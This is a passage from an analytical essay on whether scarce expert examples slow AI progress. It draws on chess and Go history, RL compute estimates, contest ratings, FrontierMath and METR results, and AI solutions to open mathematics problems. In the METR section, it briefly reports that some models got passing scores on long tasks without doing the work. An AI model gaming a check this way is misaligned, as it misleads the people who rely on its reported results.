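A model can also learn from its own rare successes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes making many attempts at hard problems, saving the successful ones and starting later attempts partway through them. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a model may need a thousand attempts to find one solution, but it can then practise from the middle of that solution any number of times. On hard reasoning problems, the method reached the same training reward twice as fast as the best alternative tested, even counting the compute used to find the first solutions, and its final reward was three times as high. Unlike AlphaStar, which needed human games to get started, the model needs only one success of its own.

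If a model never solves any of the hard problems, it needs easier ones that lead towards them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, use two copies of the same model for this. One copy writes practice problems and the other trains on them. The first copy earns a reward when the second gets better at a set of real, hard problems, so it can't score well just by writing problems that look interesting. The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The method needs a way to check answers to the hard problems, but no worked solutions to them.

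Easier versions of a problem don't always help. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared chains of related easy, medium and hard programming problems with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains helped slightly, depending on the order of training, but the overall differences were marginal. A good range of difficulty may therefore matter more than whether each problem leads directly to the next.

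### How much computation each gain takes

Finding rare successes takes a lot of computation. In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated how much, mainly from charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3. AIME scores rose steadily with each tenfold increase in computation, whether OpenAI used it for RL or to let the finished model think for longer, but they rose only half as much with RL. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation for thinking, or about 10,000 times as much for RL.

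Combining this with other estimates, Ord calculated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL. Early increases in RL had added little to the total computation because RL was such a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 by July 2025 and that other leading developers were close behind.

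The pass-rate calculation may explain such slow gains. A model with a pass rate of p needs about 1/p attempts to find one success. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems with pass rates near 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts would bring the same number of new problems within reach. This ignores anything the model learns along the way. If practice on the 1% problems raised the pass rate on the next group from 0.1% to 1%, that group would need only a tenth as many attempts. The number of attempts needed to solve hard problems therefore depends heavily on how well training carries over from slightly easier ones.

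Newer models show that Ord's estimate was a poor guide to overall progress. Ord had expected less progress from extra computation partly because pretraining had stalled, but the prediction error of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026. Models then solved open problems in mathematics, which are far harder than anything on the AIME. We can't infer from their success how much less computation RL now needs, because pretraining, training methods and thinking time all changed together. Better methods do reduce the amount of computation that Ord calculated, but it would take about 13 improvements like the twofold saving in *Reuse your FLOPs* to cancel out a factor of 10,000.

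## How long AI took to cross and pass the human range

If AI slows down where good examples run out, it should have quickly reached the level of ordinary experts, whose work is plentiful, and then taken much longer to pass the best few people. The dates that AI Impacts (2020) collected for five tasks allow a rough check.

### Five tasks

| Task | Beginner to expert | Expert to best human | Beyond the best human |
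|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 24 years (1957–1981) | 25 years (1981–2006) | Still improving in 2023 |
| Go | Over 28 years (before 1987 to 2015) | 2 years (2015–2017) | At least 3 years of gains |
| Draughts | No clear date for expert level | About 38 years from beginner (1956–1994) | 13 years, to perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | About 20 years (1998–2018) | Not established | Not established |
| ImageNet (naming what a photograph shows) | 3 years (2012–2015) | Unknown, since nobody has tested the best people | Slower gains up to 2020 |

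AI Impacts mostly dates only the start and end of the human range, so the expert dates for chess and Go come from other sources. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years from beginner to superhuman, and a footnote puts professional level at a rating of 2200. A forum member's timeline in *What was the top Chess engine before it was Stockfish, Komodo or Houdini?* (2018) lists Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program, at a rating of 2258 in 1981. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives over 30 years for the whole range. The table splits this period at 2015, when AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui.

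The other endpoints are rough too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and calls its data somewhat unreliable. Its end date is the year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) counts from the original game to AlphaStar's win over a strong professional at the sequel. That professional had finished around 13th in a world championship series, so the win shows that AlphaStar played at a high professional level, but not that it was better than everyone.

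Chess programs took as long to get from expert to champion as from beginner to expert, while Go programs took decades to cross the lower part of the human range and two years to cross the top. These times depend partly on how much effort people put in. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs before DeepMind started working on the game with far more money and computing power.

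The climb in chess looks long partly because its start and end dates come from different kinds of computer. Cray Blitz needed a supercomputer to pass 2200 in 1981, while the 2006 date is for a program on a home computer. Home computers didn't pass 2200 until 1993, so they covered the same range in 13 years. Deep Blue, running on specialised hardware, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

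### Chess engines as a control

Classical chess engines are a useful test case because they didn't learn to play by imitating people. Programmers wrote rules for judging a position, and the engine looked ahead as far as its computer allowed. If these engines improved more slowly near world-champion level, a shortage of expert games couldn't be the reason. They did have some human help, including books of opening moves prepared by specialists, but they didn't need better players' games to search more deeply.

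Since 1984, the Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings based on games between programs. A forum thread lists the top-rated program at the end of each year up to 2017, and *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) gives a later figure. The best human rating was about 2850 when engines reached that level.

| Period | Leading engine's rating | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | 1827 to 2138 | 62 |
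| 1990–1997 | 2138 to 2418 | 40 |
| 1997–2001 | 2418 to 2709 | 73 |
| 2001–2005 | 2709 to 2808 | 25 |
| 2005–2008 | 2808 to 3238 | 143 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 |
| 2013–2017 | 3241 to 3406 | 41 |
| 2017–2023 | 3406 to 3586 | 30 |

Progress slowed just below the top of the human range. Between 2001 and 2005 the leading engine gained only 25 points a year and ended 43 points short of Kasparov. It was not trained on grandmasters' games, so a lack of better games did not cause the slowdown, though that would have seemed an obvious explanation if the engine had been a network trained on them. Over the next three years the leader gained 430 points. A few years of slow progress near human level are therefore weak evidence of a data shortage, even in a system that does learn from people.

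Over longer periods the pace changed much less. The leader's rating rose 51 points a year in the 19 years before it reached 2800, at the end of 2004, and 41 points a year in the 19 years after. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes progress from 1985 to 2007 as fairly smooth, at about 50 points a year.

The largest jump, 303 points in 2008, was partly due to new equipment. The association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list at the same time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump as four years of normal progress at once, and finds no jump in the record equal to ten years of progress or more.

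Gains from better software can be separated only roughly from gains from faster computers. In *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, fierz adjusted old ratings to a common standard and estimated that software alone had added nearly 750 points between 1997 and 2015. On those figures, engines gained 34 points a year up to 2005, when they were still below the best humans, and 48 a year afterwards. Another forum member thought the true total was 450 at most and found problems with the adjustment for 1997. The figures for 2006 to 2015 are more reliable because they all come from one rating list with comparable hardware, and they show a gain of 368 points, or 41 a year. Software on that list also improved by over 100 points between 2008 and 2012, when the leader on the Swedish list didn't improve at all, so part of that long stall seems peculiar to the Swedish list.

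Recent gains may look smaller than they are because top engines now draw so many of their games. A participant in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021) warns that one common way of calculating ratings might understate the latest improvements by as much as half. Engines stopped being a clean control after 2017, as many of them adopted neural networks. In May 2023 Leela, which learned from self-play, became the first program rated above 3600 on the Swedish list, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). By December, after more games, its rating had fallen to 3586, and its 4-point lead over Stockfish was well within the margin of error.

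Steady progress over time doesn't mean steady returns on computing power, since computers were getting faster throughout. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* measured those returns by running one classical engine, Stockfish 8, against itself with half the thinking time, then half again, down to a very low level. Read upwards, the results look like this:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per doubling |
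|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

Each row covers four doublings. The engine gained far less from extra computation at the top, although it did not learn from human examples and so could not run short of them. Part of the drop may be specific to Stockfish 8, since another engine, Houdini, kept gaining for longer. Grace (2013) describes a similar result from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson had versions of the chess machine Belle play each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, about 850 points below today's best human players, and less after that.

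A curve that flattens as computation grows isn't enough to show that a model lacks examples. A researcher would also need to compare it with the curve for a system that doesn't use examples.

### Systems that learned from people

Poker offers another control, because the strongest programs worked out their strategies without copying players. They did this by calculating how much better other choices would have done. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a program for limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, was playing better than average in 1997. A later program, Polaris, narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of professionals in 2008. In 2015, a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game. Programs took eleven years to get from above average to professional level, and seven more to reach practically perfect play.

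Image classification depended on human examples, because people had labelled the pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its untrained level on five people who tried the task with five guesses per picture. Their median accuracy was 81%. Its trained level came from an annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures and still got 5.1% wrong. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, and passed the annotator's without any visible delay.

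After that, the error rate fell more slowly in percentage points. A rate of 4.5% can't drop another ten points, so the time it takes to halve is a better measure of progress. Between 2012 and 2015, the error rate halved about every 20 months. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates a program with half the human error rate to 2017, about two years after programs first matched people, so the halving was only slightly slower. It also reports that about 6% of the labels are wrong, which means a program can be marked wrong for a correct answer, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

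The people who labelled ImageNet also didn't need to be exceptionally good at the test. They mostly confirmed whether a picture showed a particular object, which is easier than choosing among a thousand categories, some of them nearly identical breeds of dog. A program could beat a trained annotator by learning from many of these easier judgements, so ImageNet is a poor guide to fields where only a top expert can supply the right answer.

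Go is the best case for comparing systems that did and didn't use human games, since DeepMind built both. Before AlphaGo, programs had improved by about one stone (a step in the handicap system) a year, but unevenly. In one challenge, the handicap at which programs could beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but stayed the same over a different three-year period.

AlphaGo, which trained on human games and then by playing itself, kept improving at nearly the same rate as it passed the best players. On DeepMind's ratings, it gained 595 points in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, or 119 a month. It gained another 1,119 in the ten months before AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins against professionals, or 112 a month. DeepMind changed the design and hardware along the way, so these figures show the progress of a well-funded project, not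 of a single training run.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, passed through the same levels in a single training run. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates from its training curve that it matched about the 1,000th-best human after 15 hours and was somewhat better than the best human after 40, with less than a threefold increase in computation. Greenblatt guesses that the original AlphaGo needed a substantially larger increase for the same improvement, but describes the evidence as circumstantial. If that guess is right, starting from human games gave AlphaGo an early advantage but made its later improvement slower.

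StarCraft provides less evidence than it seems to. AlphaStar reached the upper end of the human range through practice, but its place in that range depends on how far the rules let it control the game faster and more accurately than any person. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) largely agrees with critics who thought the early version beat professionals because of this advantage.

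These histories show that programs that search or practise can pass the top of the human range. They don't show whether a program that only imitates people would stop improving there, because none of these systems tried to reach the top by imitation at a task where the only good examples were the best people's work.

### Language models in contests

Language models start with a great deal of imitation, and contests record how they compare with people. Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, rates its contestants much as chess does. OpenAI reported these results for its models, with dates of announcement:

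| Model | Date | Rating | Contestants it beat | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11% | −1.2 SD |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62% | +0.3 SD |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89% | +1.2 SD |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8% | +2.9 SD |

The last column assumes a bell curve. The largest gain came at the top, where examples are scarcest. But GPT-4o had learned to program mostly from human code, while OpenAI trained the other three with large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As in StarCraft, imitation left the model well inside the human range, and practice took it to the top. These results are good evidence that practice works where a computer can check the answer, but they give no reason to expect the same gains where it can't.

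AI improved similarly at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. In 2024 a version of o1 scored at the 49th percentile of contestants under the contest's own rules. A year later OpenAI's entry would have come sixth out of 330, around the 98th percentile. On a bell curve, that is a gain of about 2 standard deviations.

Progress was also quick in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems worked for days on some of them. In 2025 general models from DeepMind and OpenAI worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and both scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. They solved the first five problems but not the sixth, while five students got perfect scores. That September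 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, one more than the best human team.

Such contests can show that a model has reached the level of the best humans, but they show little about how fast it improves afterwards, because they can't measure progress beyond a perfect score. Their problems are also meant to be solved in hours by people who have trained on similar ones. After 2025, unsolved research problems were the better test.

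### Rank or standard deviations

Percentiles can't describe how much a model improves after it has passed everyone in a field, so forecasters need another measure. In the June 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried two rules. Both use effective compute, which treats doubling the efficiency of training as equivalent to doubling the computation. They assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute provides three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25 times as fast and with greater skill. In the rank model, the greater skill improves the AI's position among professionals 20-fold, while in the other model it moves the AI up by 1.2 standard deviations.

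An AI that ranks about 300,000th in a field of 2 million people is roughly 1 SD above the median. This is a reasonable starting point because Greenblatt intends the rank model only for the top quarter or so of a profession.

| Tenfold increases | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000th | 300,000th (+1 SD) |
| 1 | 15,000th | 28,000th (+2.2 SD) |
| 2 | 750th | 670th (+3.4 SD) |
| 3 | 38th | 4th (+4.6 SD) |
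| 4 | 2nd | Best in about 150 such fields (+5.8 SD) |
| 5 | Best in about 11 such fields | Best in about 390,000 such fields (+7 SD) |

Past first place, values in both columns refer to the best person in the same profession across many imagined copies of the Earth. The models barely differ for the first two tenfold increases, then diverge quickly. Starting from about 700th place, the AI passes the best person after one or two more tenfold increases under the SD model, and after two or three under the rank model.

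The difference comes from how fast the number of better people falls. If C is the number of tenfold increases and a is a constant, the share of people who are still ahead of the AI is roughly

rank model: 10^(−aC)

SD model: 10^(−(aC)²)

Each increase cuts the number of people ahead by the same proportion in the rank model, but by a larger proportion than the last in the SD model, because a bell curve thins out faster the further up it you go.

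Under the rank model, progress therefore slows when skill is measured in SD. In the example, the first increase is 1.4 SD, and the next four are 0.9, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.6. Greenblatt thinks the rank model is closer to the truth near the top of the human range, because under the SD model AI would cross that region faster than it has in the past. The essay doesn't list the cases behind this impression.

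Chess engines don't obviously support it. They gained about 50 rating points a year, with no lasting change in pace near the top of the human range. Because the number of players falls so quickly at higher ratings, steady progress in rating meant accelerating progress in rank, as the SD model predicts. This is only a rough test, because it measures progress over time, while the models describe progress with effective compute.

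Greenblatt finds that the rank model predicts far too slow an improvement once AI passes the best human. A Go program trained with all the computation now affordable might be three to eight tenfold increases past the point where AI first beat the best player. At five increases, the rank model predicts that the program would be as good as the best player from about 3 million Earths. Greenblatt believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could match it. The SD model allows for this, although the comparison with imaginary people eventually stops working because human ability probably has a physical limit at around 7 to 9 SD above the median.

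The 1.2 SD figure is based on very little data. Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, on exams where the spread of human scores is known. The gain was 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 in calculus. These are tests for students, and most of the improvement was within the ordinary human range.

The essay also draws on the sequence from o1-preview to o1 to o3, in which each model was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces and the AIME. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, but the difference in computation between o1-preview and o1 is a guess. OpenAI's percentiles also imply less equal steps on Codeforces, of 0.9 and about 1.65 SD. The first step cut the share of contestants ahead of the model from 38% to 11%, a factor of 3.5, and the second cut it to 0.2%, a factor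 of 55. As Greenblatt argues, steps like these fit the SD model better than a constant factor of 20, even though the last one was close to the top.

Other comparisons give much larger estimates. AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating that relationship to a brain ten times the size gives up to 6 SD. That extrapolation covers about 20 standard deviations of brain size, so it is weak evidence, and Greenblatt gives it little weight. Still, the estimates range from 0.5 to 6 SD, and almost none of the data describes an AI better than every human in a profession, where the choice of model matters most.

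The choice between the rank model and the SD model greatly changes forecasts. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude, in the first year after AI takes over AI research at a company. Suppose the AI starts out as good as the 10th-best researcher in the field. Under the rank model, after a year it would be the best among the researchers in about 6 million such fields. Under the SD model, it would be 6 or 7 SD above the best living person, which is more than the gap between the median professional and the best. Even then, extra skill might be worth little in some fields, and we can't tell which ones from differences between people, because no one has been that far ahead.

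Greenblatt also suggests avoiding both models by timing how long AI takes to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few. If that took two years, five more years at the same rate would add two and a half gaps of the same size. The measurement would have to account for any help AI was already giving to research. It would also come from the part of the range where human examples are running out. If that scarcity slowed progress near the level of the best researchers, a forecast based on the measurement would extend the slowdown, whether or not its cause continued.

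## Where recent gains have fallen across difficulty

Comparing recent gains on easy and hard tasks is another way to look for the effect of scarce examples. If models improve more slowly where fewer people can provide examples, newer models should have gained least on the hardest tasks. The result depends partly on how researchers decide which tasks are hard.

### Measures of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It gives tasks, mostly in programming, to paid testers with an eight-hour limit. As a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful testers' times.

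Ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter. If only two of ten people finished within eight hours, METR would record a time under eight hours, although most people might need several days. The testers also know little about the project, and someone familiar with it would often finish sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Time also doesn't show how rare a skill is. Transcribing a long recording takes all day, but almost anyone can do it. A top mathematician might need ten minutes to find a step that most people would never find.

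Experts can also sort tasks into tiers, as they did for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. These tiers reflect what people find hard, and a problem may be in Tier 4 mainly because few people know the relevant theory, which a model may have learned in pretraining. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that every FrontierMath problem has a short answer, such as a whole number, so that a computer can mark it. A model might therefore find the answer by calculation or a good guess, without the proof that makes the problem hard for a mathematician.

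In their study of easy and hard training questions, Kordi and colleagues instead based difficulty on how many models answered each question correctly. This method can exaggerate later progress on the hardest questions. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of answering each question in a set correctly. All five will fail on the same 17% or so by chance, and a researcher might classify those questions as ones no model can solve. A sixth model, no better than the others, would then solve about 30% of them.

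Researchers can estimate how hard an unsolved problem is by counting the years it has been open or the papers that mention it. But a problem can stay open because nobody has tried very hard to solve it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the thousands of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of those AI has solved were obscure and had fairly straightforward solutions. Some had already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that people had solved years earlier. Mentions in papers are a better guide to how much mathematicians care about a problem than to how hard it is.

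### Why a fixed test seems to slow down

A model can improve at a constant rate while its score on a fixed set of questions rises more and more slowly. This is easier to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the table below, a model's odds rise fivefold every year on both tiers of an invented test.

| Year | Easier tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
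| 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 2 | 99% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 98.6% |

The hardest tier gains 26 points in the first year, 38 in the second, 20 in the third and only 5 in the fourth. From percentages alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that progress was stalling in the last two years, or that the model was improving almost ten times as fast on hard questions as on easy ones in the second year. Comparisons between tiers should therefore use odds as well as percentages.

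### FrontierMath by tier

On FrontierMath, models have gained at least as much on the hardest tier as on the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in late 2025 on Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks. The first row of the next table comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the second from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

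| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, original questions | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected questions | 87% | 88% |

A 12-point gap between the tiers disappeared by mid-2026. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on Tiers 1 to 3 and twelvefold on Tier 4. However, the two rows don't use the same questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so some of the gain came from better questions. The corrections would have helped Tier 4 most if the research-level problems had more errors to begin with, which is plausible because they are harder to check.

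Tier 4 is also small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that 295 of the 338 problems left after the update are in the lower tiers. Each of the remaining 43 is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead isn't meaningful. Still, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026, and it is hard to explain all of that gain by corrections.

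OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could in principle have raised its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tier 4 show no sign of this. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 OpenAI couldn't see.

The faulty questions may also have capped scores, however capable the models were. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave GPT-5 each problem 32 times and estimated that the models of the time could ever solve less than 70% of the problems. Models had by then solved 57% at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In May 2026, a review found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 67%. The closeness of that figure to the estimate could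 be a coincidence, but a plateau near 67% would have looked like a limit on AI.

### Longer tasks in programming

FrontierMath is about specialised knowledge. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they show how gains in coding vary with the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

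chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes people and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. The model's time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates that the best public models in early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks that take about an hour and a half. These two points imply that b is 2/3, so making a task eight times longer divides the odds of success by four. The same models would then succeed on about 20% of 96-hour tasks.

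Time horizons have also been growing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time has fallen from more than seven months to under four.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, which means that the curve of success rate against task length shifts towards longer tasks without changing shape. A tenfold rise in the horizon then multiplies the odds of success by about 4.6 for tasks of every length. In percentage points, the gain is larger on long tasks. Success on a 96-hour task would go from 20% to 54%, compared with 80% to 95% on a 90-minute task.

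The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the updated set has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do. This is one reason the 12-hour estimate has a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR also reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, because models sometimes get a passing score without doing the work.

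These tasks also provide little evidence of how models do on work that only a few programmers could manage. Ordinary professionals can do them, so there should be plenty of examples of the skills involved. The results do show that length alone isn't slowing models down, which matters for real projects.

Results on software security are less even. AI has helped people find many more flaws in 2026, but METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that discovery has generally sped up less for the more severe categories. Known cases of attackers exploiting a flaw have grown much more slowly than the total number of flaws found. AI may be better at finding minor flaws, but severity measures how much damage a flaw could do, not how hard it is to find. People had probably already searched harder for severe flaws, leaving fewer for AI to find.

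### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a more direct test, because no human solution exists for a model to copy. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline for how hard a problem AI could solve. By September, Litt (2026) was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems resolve major open questions without human help.

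On 6 October OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of the results solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. Of all the results, 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

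Most of the results took little effort by the standards of research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. A conjecture about every graph, for instance, is false if it fails for one graph, and a computer can sometimes find such a graph by trying many candidates. Proving the conjecture usually takes an argument that covers every graph. If AI had solved problems mainly by searching for counterexamples, its results would have been weak evidence of mathematical skill.

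In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

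The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how primes are spread out. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November after working with internal versions of Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead towards the end. An expert therefore chose the problem and steered much of the work, unlike in most of OpenAI's results.

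The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and others checked it within 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator. A version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines. Checking by computer let people trust the first version long before anyone could have read it.

### Success rates among the problems attempted

As Adamczewski and Bloom note, the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. In August, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company had tried. OpenAI later said it had posed about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The 372 results are 9% of that total, or about 6% counting only complete solutions.

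Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. Bloom chose the Erdős problems still open in August 2026 that seemed hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the others resolved none.

Extra attempts, often with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five solved conjectures. Most of the problems were either fairly easy or almost impossible for this model. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed all 172 attempts at 56 others. If it had even a 2% chance per attempt on those 56, it would fail all 172 only about 3% of the time.

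Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's release. These include at least 12 that Astra had never solved. A pass rate close to zero in September was therefore a poor guide to what a stronger model could do in October.

These results come from lists that people drew up in different ways:

| List | How its makers chose the problems | Solved | Share |
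|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October problems | OpenAI's own selection | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
| ProofAtlas top 500 | Importance | 90 by OpenAI's release | 18% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Difficulty and interest | 17 of 68 by October | 25% |
| djbinder's top 100 | Mentions in papers | 32 in six months | 32% |

The ProofAtlas list comes from *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), in which language models compared pairs of problems for importance. Leech and colleagues counted how many of the list's entries appear in OpenAI's results. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure covers one model and one release, whereas the bottom two rows count solutions by anyone.

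OpenAI's own results allow a fairer comparison. If OpenAI gave its model all 500 problems on the ProofAtlas list, it had results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. If it gave the model fewer of the 500, the gap is wider. So the model did better on important problems than on the rest, unless single results often settled several entries.

So fame and importance are poor measures of how hard a problem is for AI. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems. The result closest to the Riemann hypothesis, for example, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Models can also learn from decades of partial results and failed attempts on famous problems. That would fit a weaker version of the argument from rarity, in which a model needs good examples of work near a problem but not an example of its solution.

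### How far the proofs reuse known methods

Many of the proofs combine existing ideas. In May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says that nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. Within days, related techniques helped solve other important problems.

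In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes how two of OpenAI's solutions used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with a colleague, and he thought the two problems OpenAI solved with it could hardly be further apart.

In October OpenAI also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the region where they could have been. Experts had not expected anyone to prove so much without proving the full hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues rate the proof's originality as low, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

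Other results look more original. OpenAI's release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told him the proof uses a completely new and bizarre code. Moshkovitz had expected a more natural one.

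It is too early to say how common such inventions are. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that novelty is hard to judge, because solving even a famous problem may take only a known method with a small change that everyone missed. Human mathematicians also mostly combine known methods.

Reusing known methods still matters to the question of how much scarce examples limit AI. Abreu and colleagues found that their small models struggled to combine facts that different experts knew, but the October results include techniques from distant fields that no human expert had combined. If much of top-level mathematics consists of such combinations, the scarcity of finished breakthroughs to learn from will hold AI back less than the skill-by-skill calculation in the argument from rarity implies.

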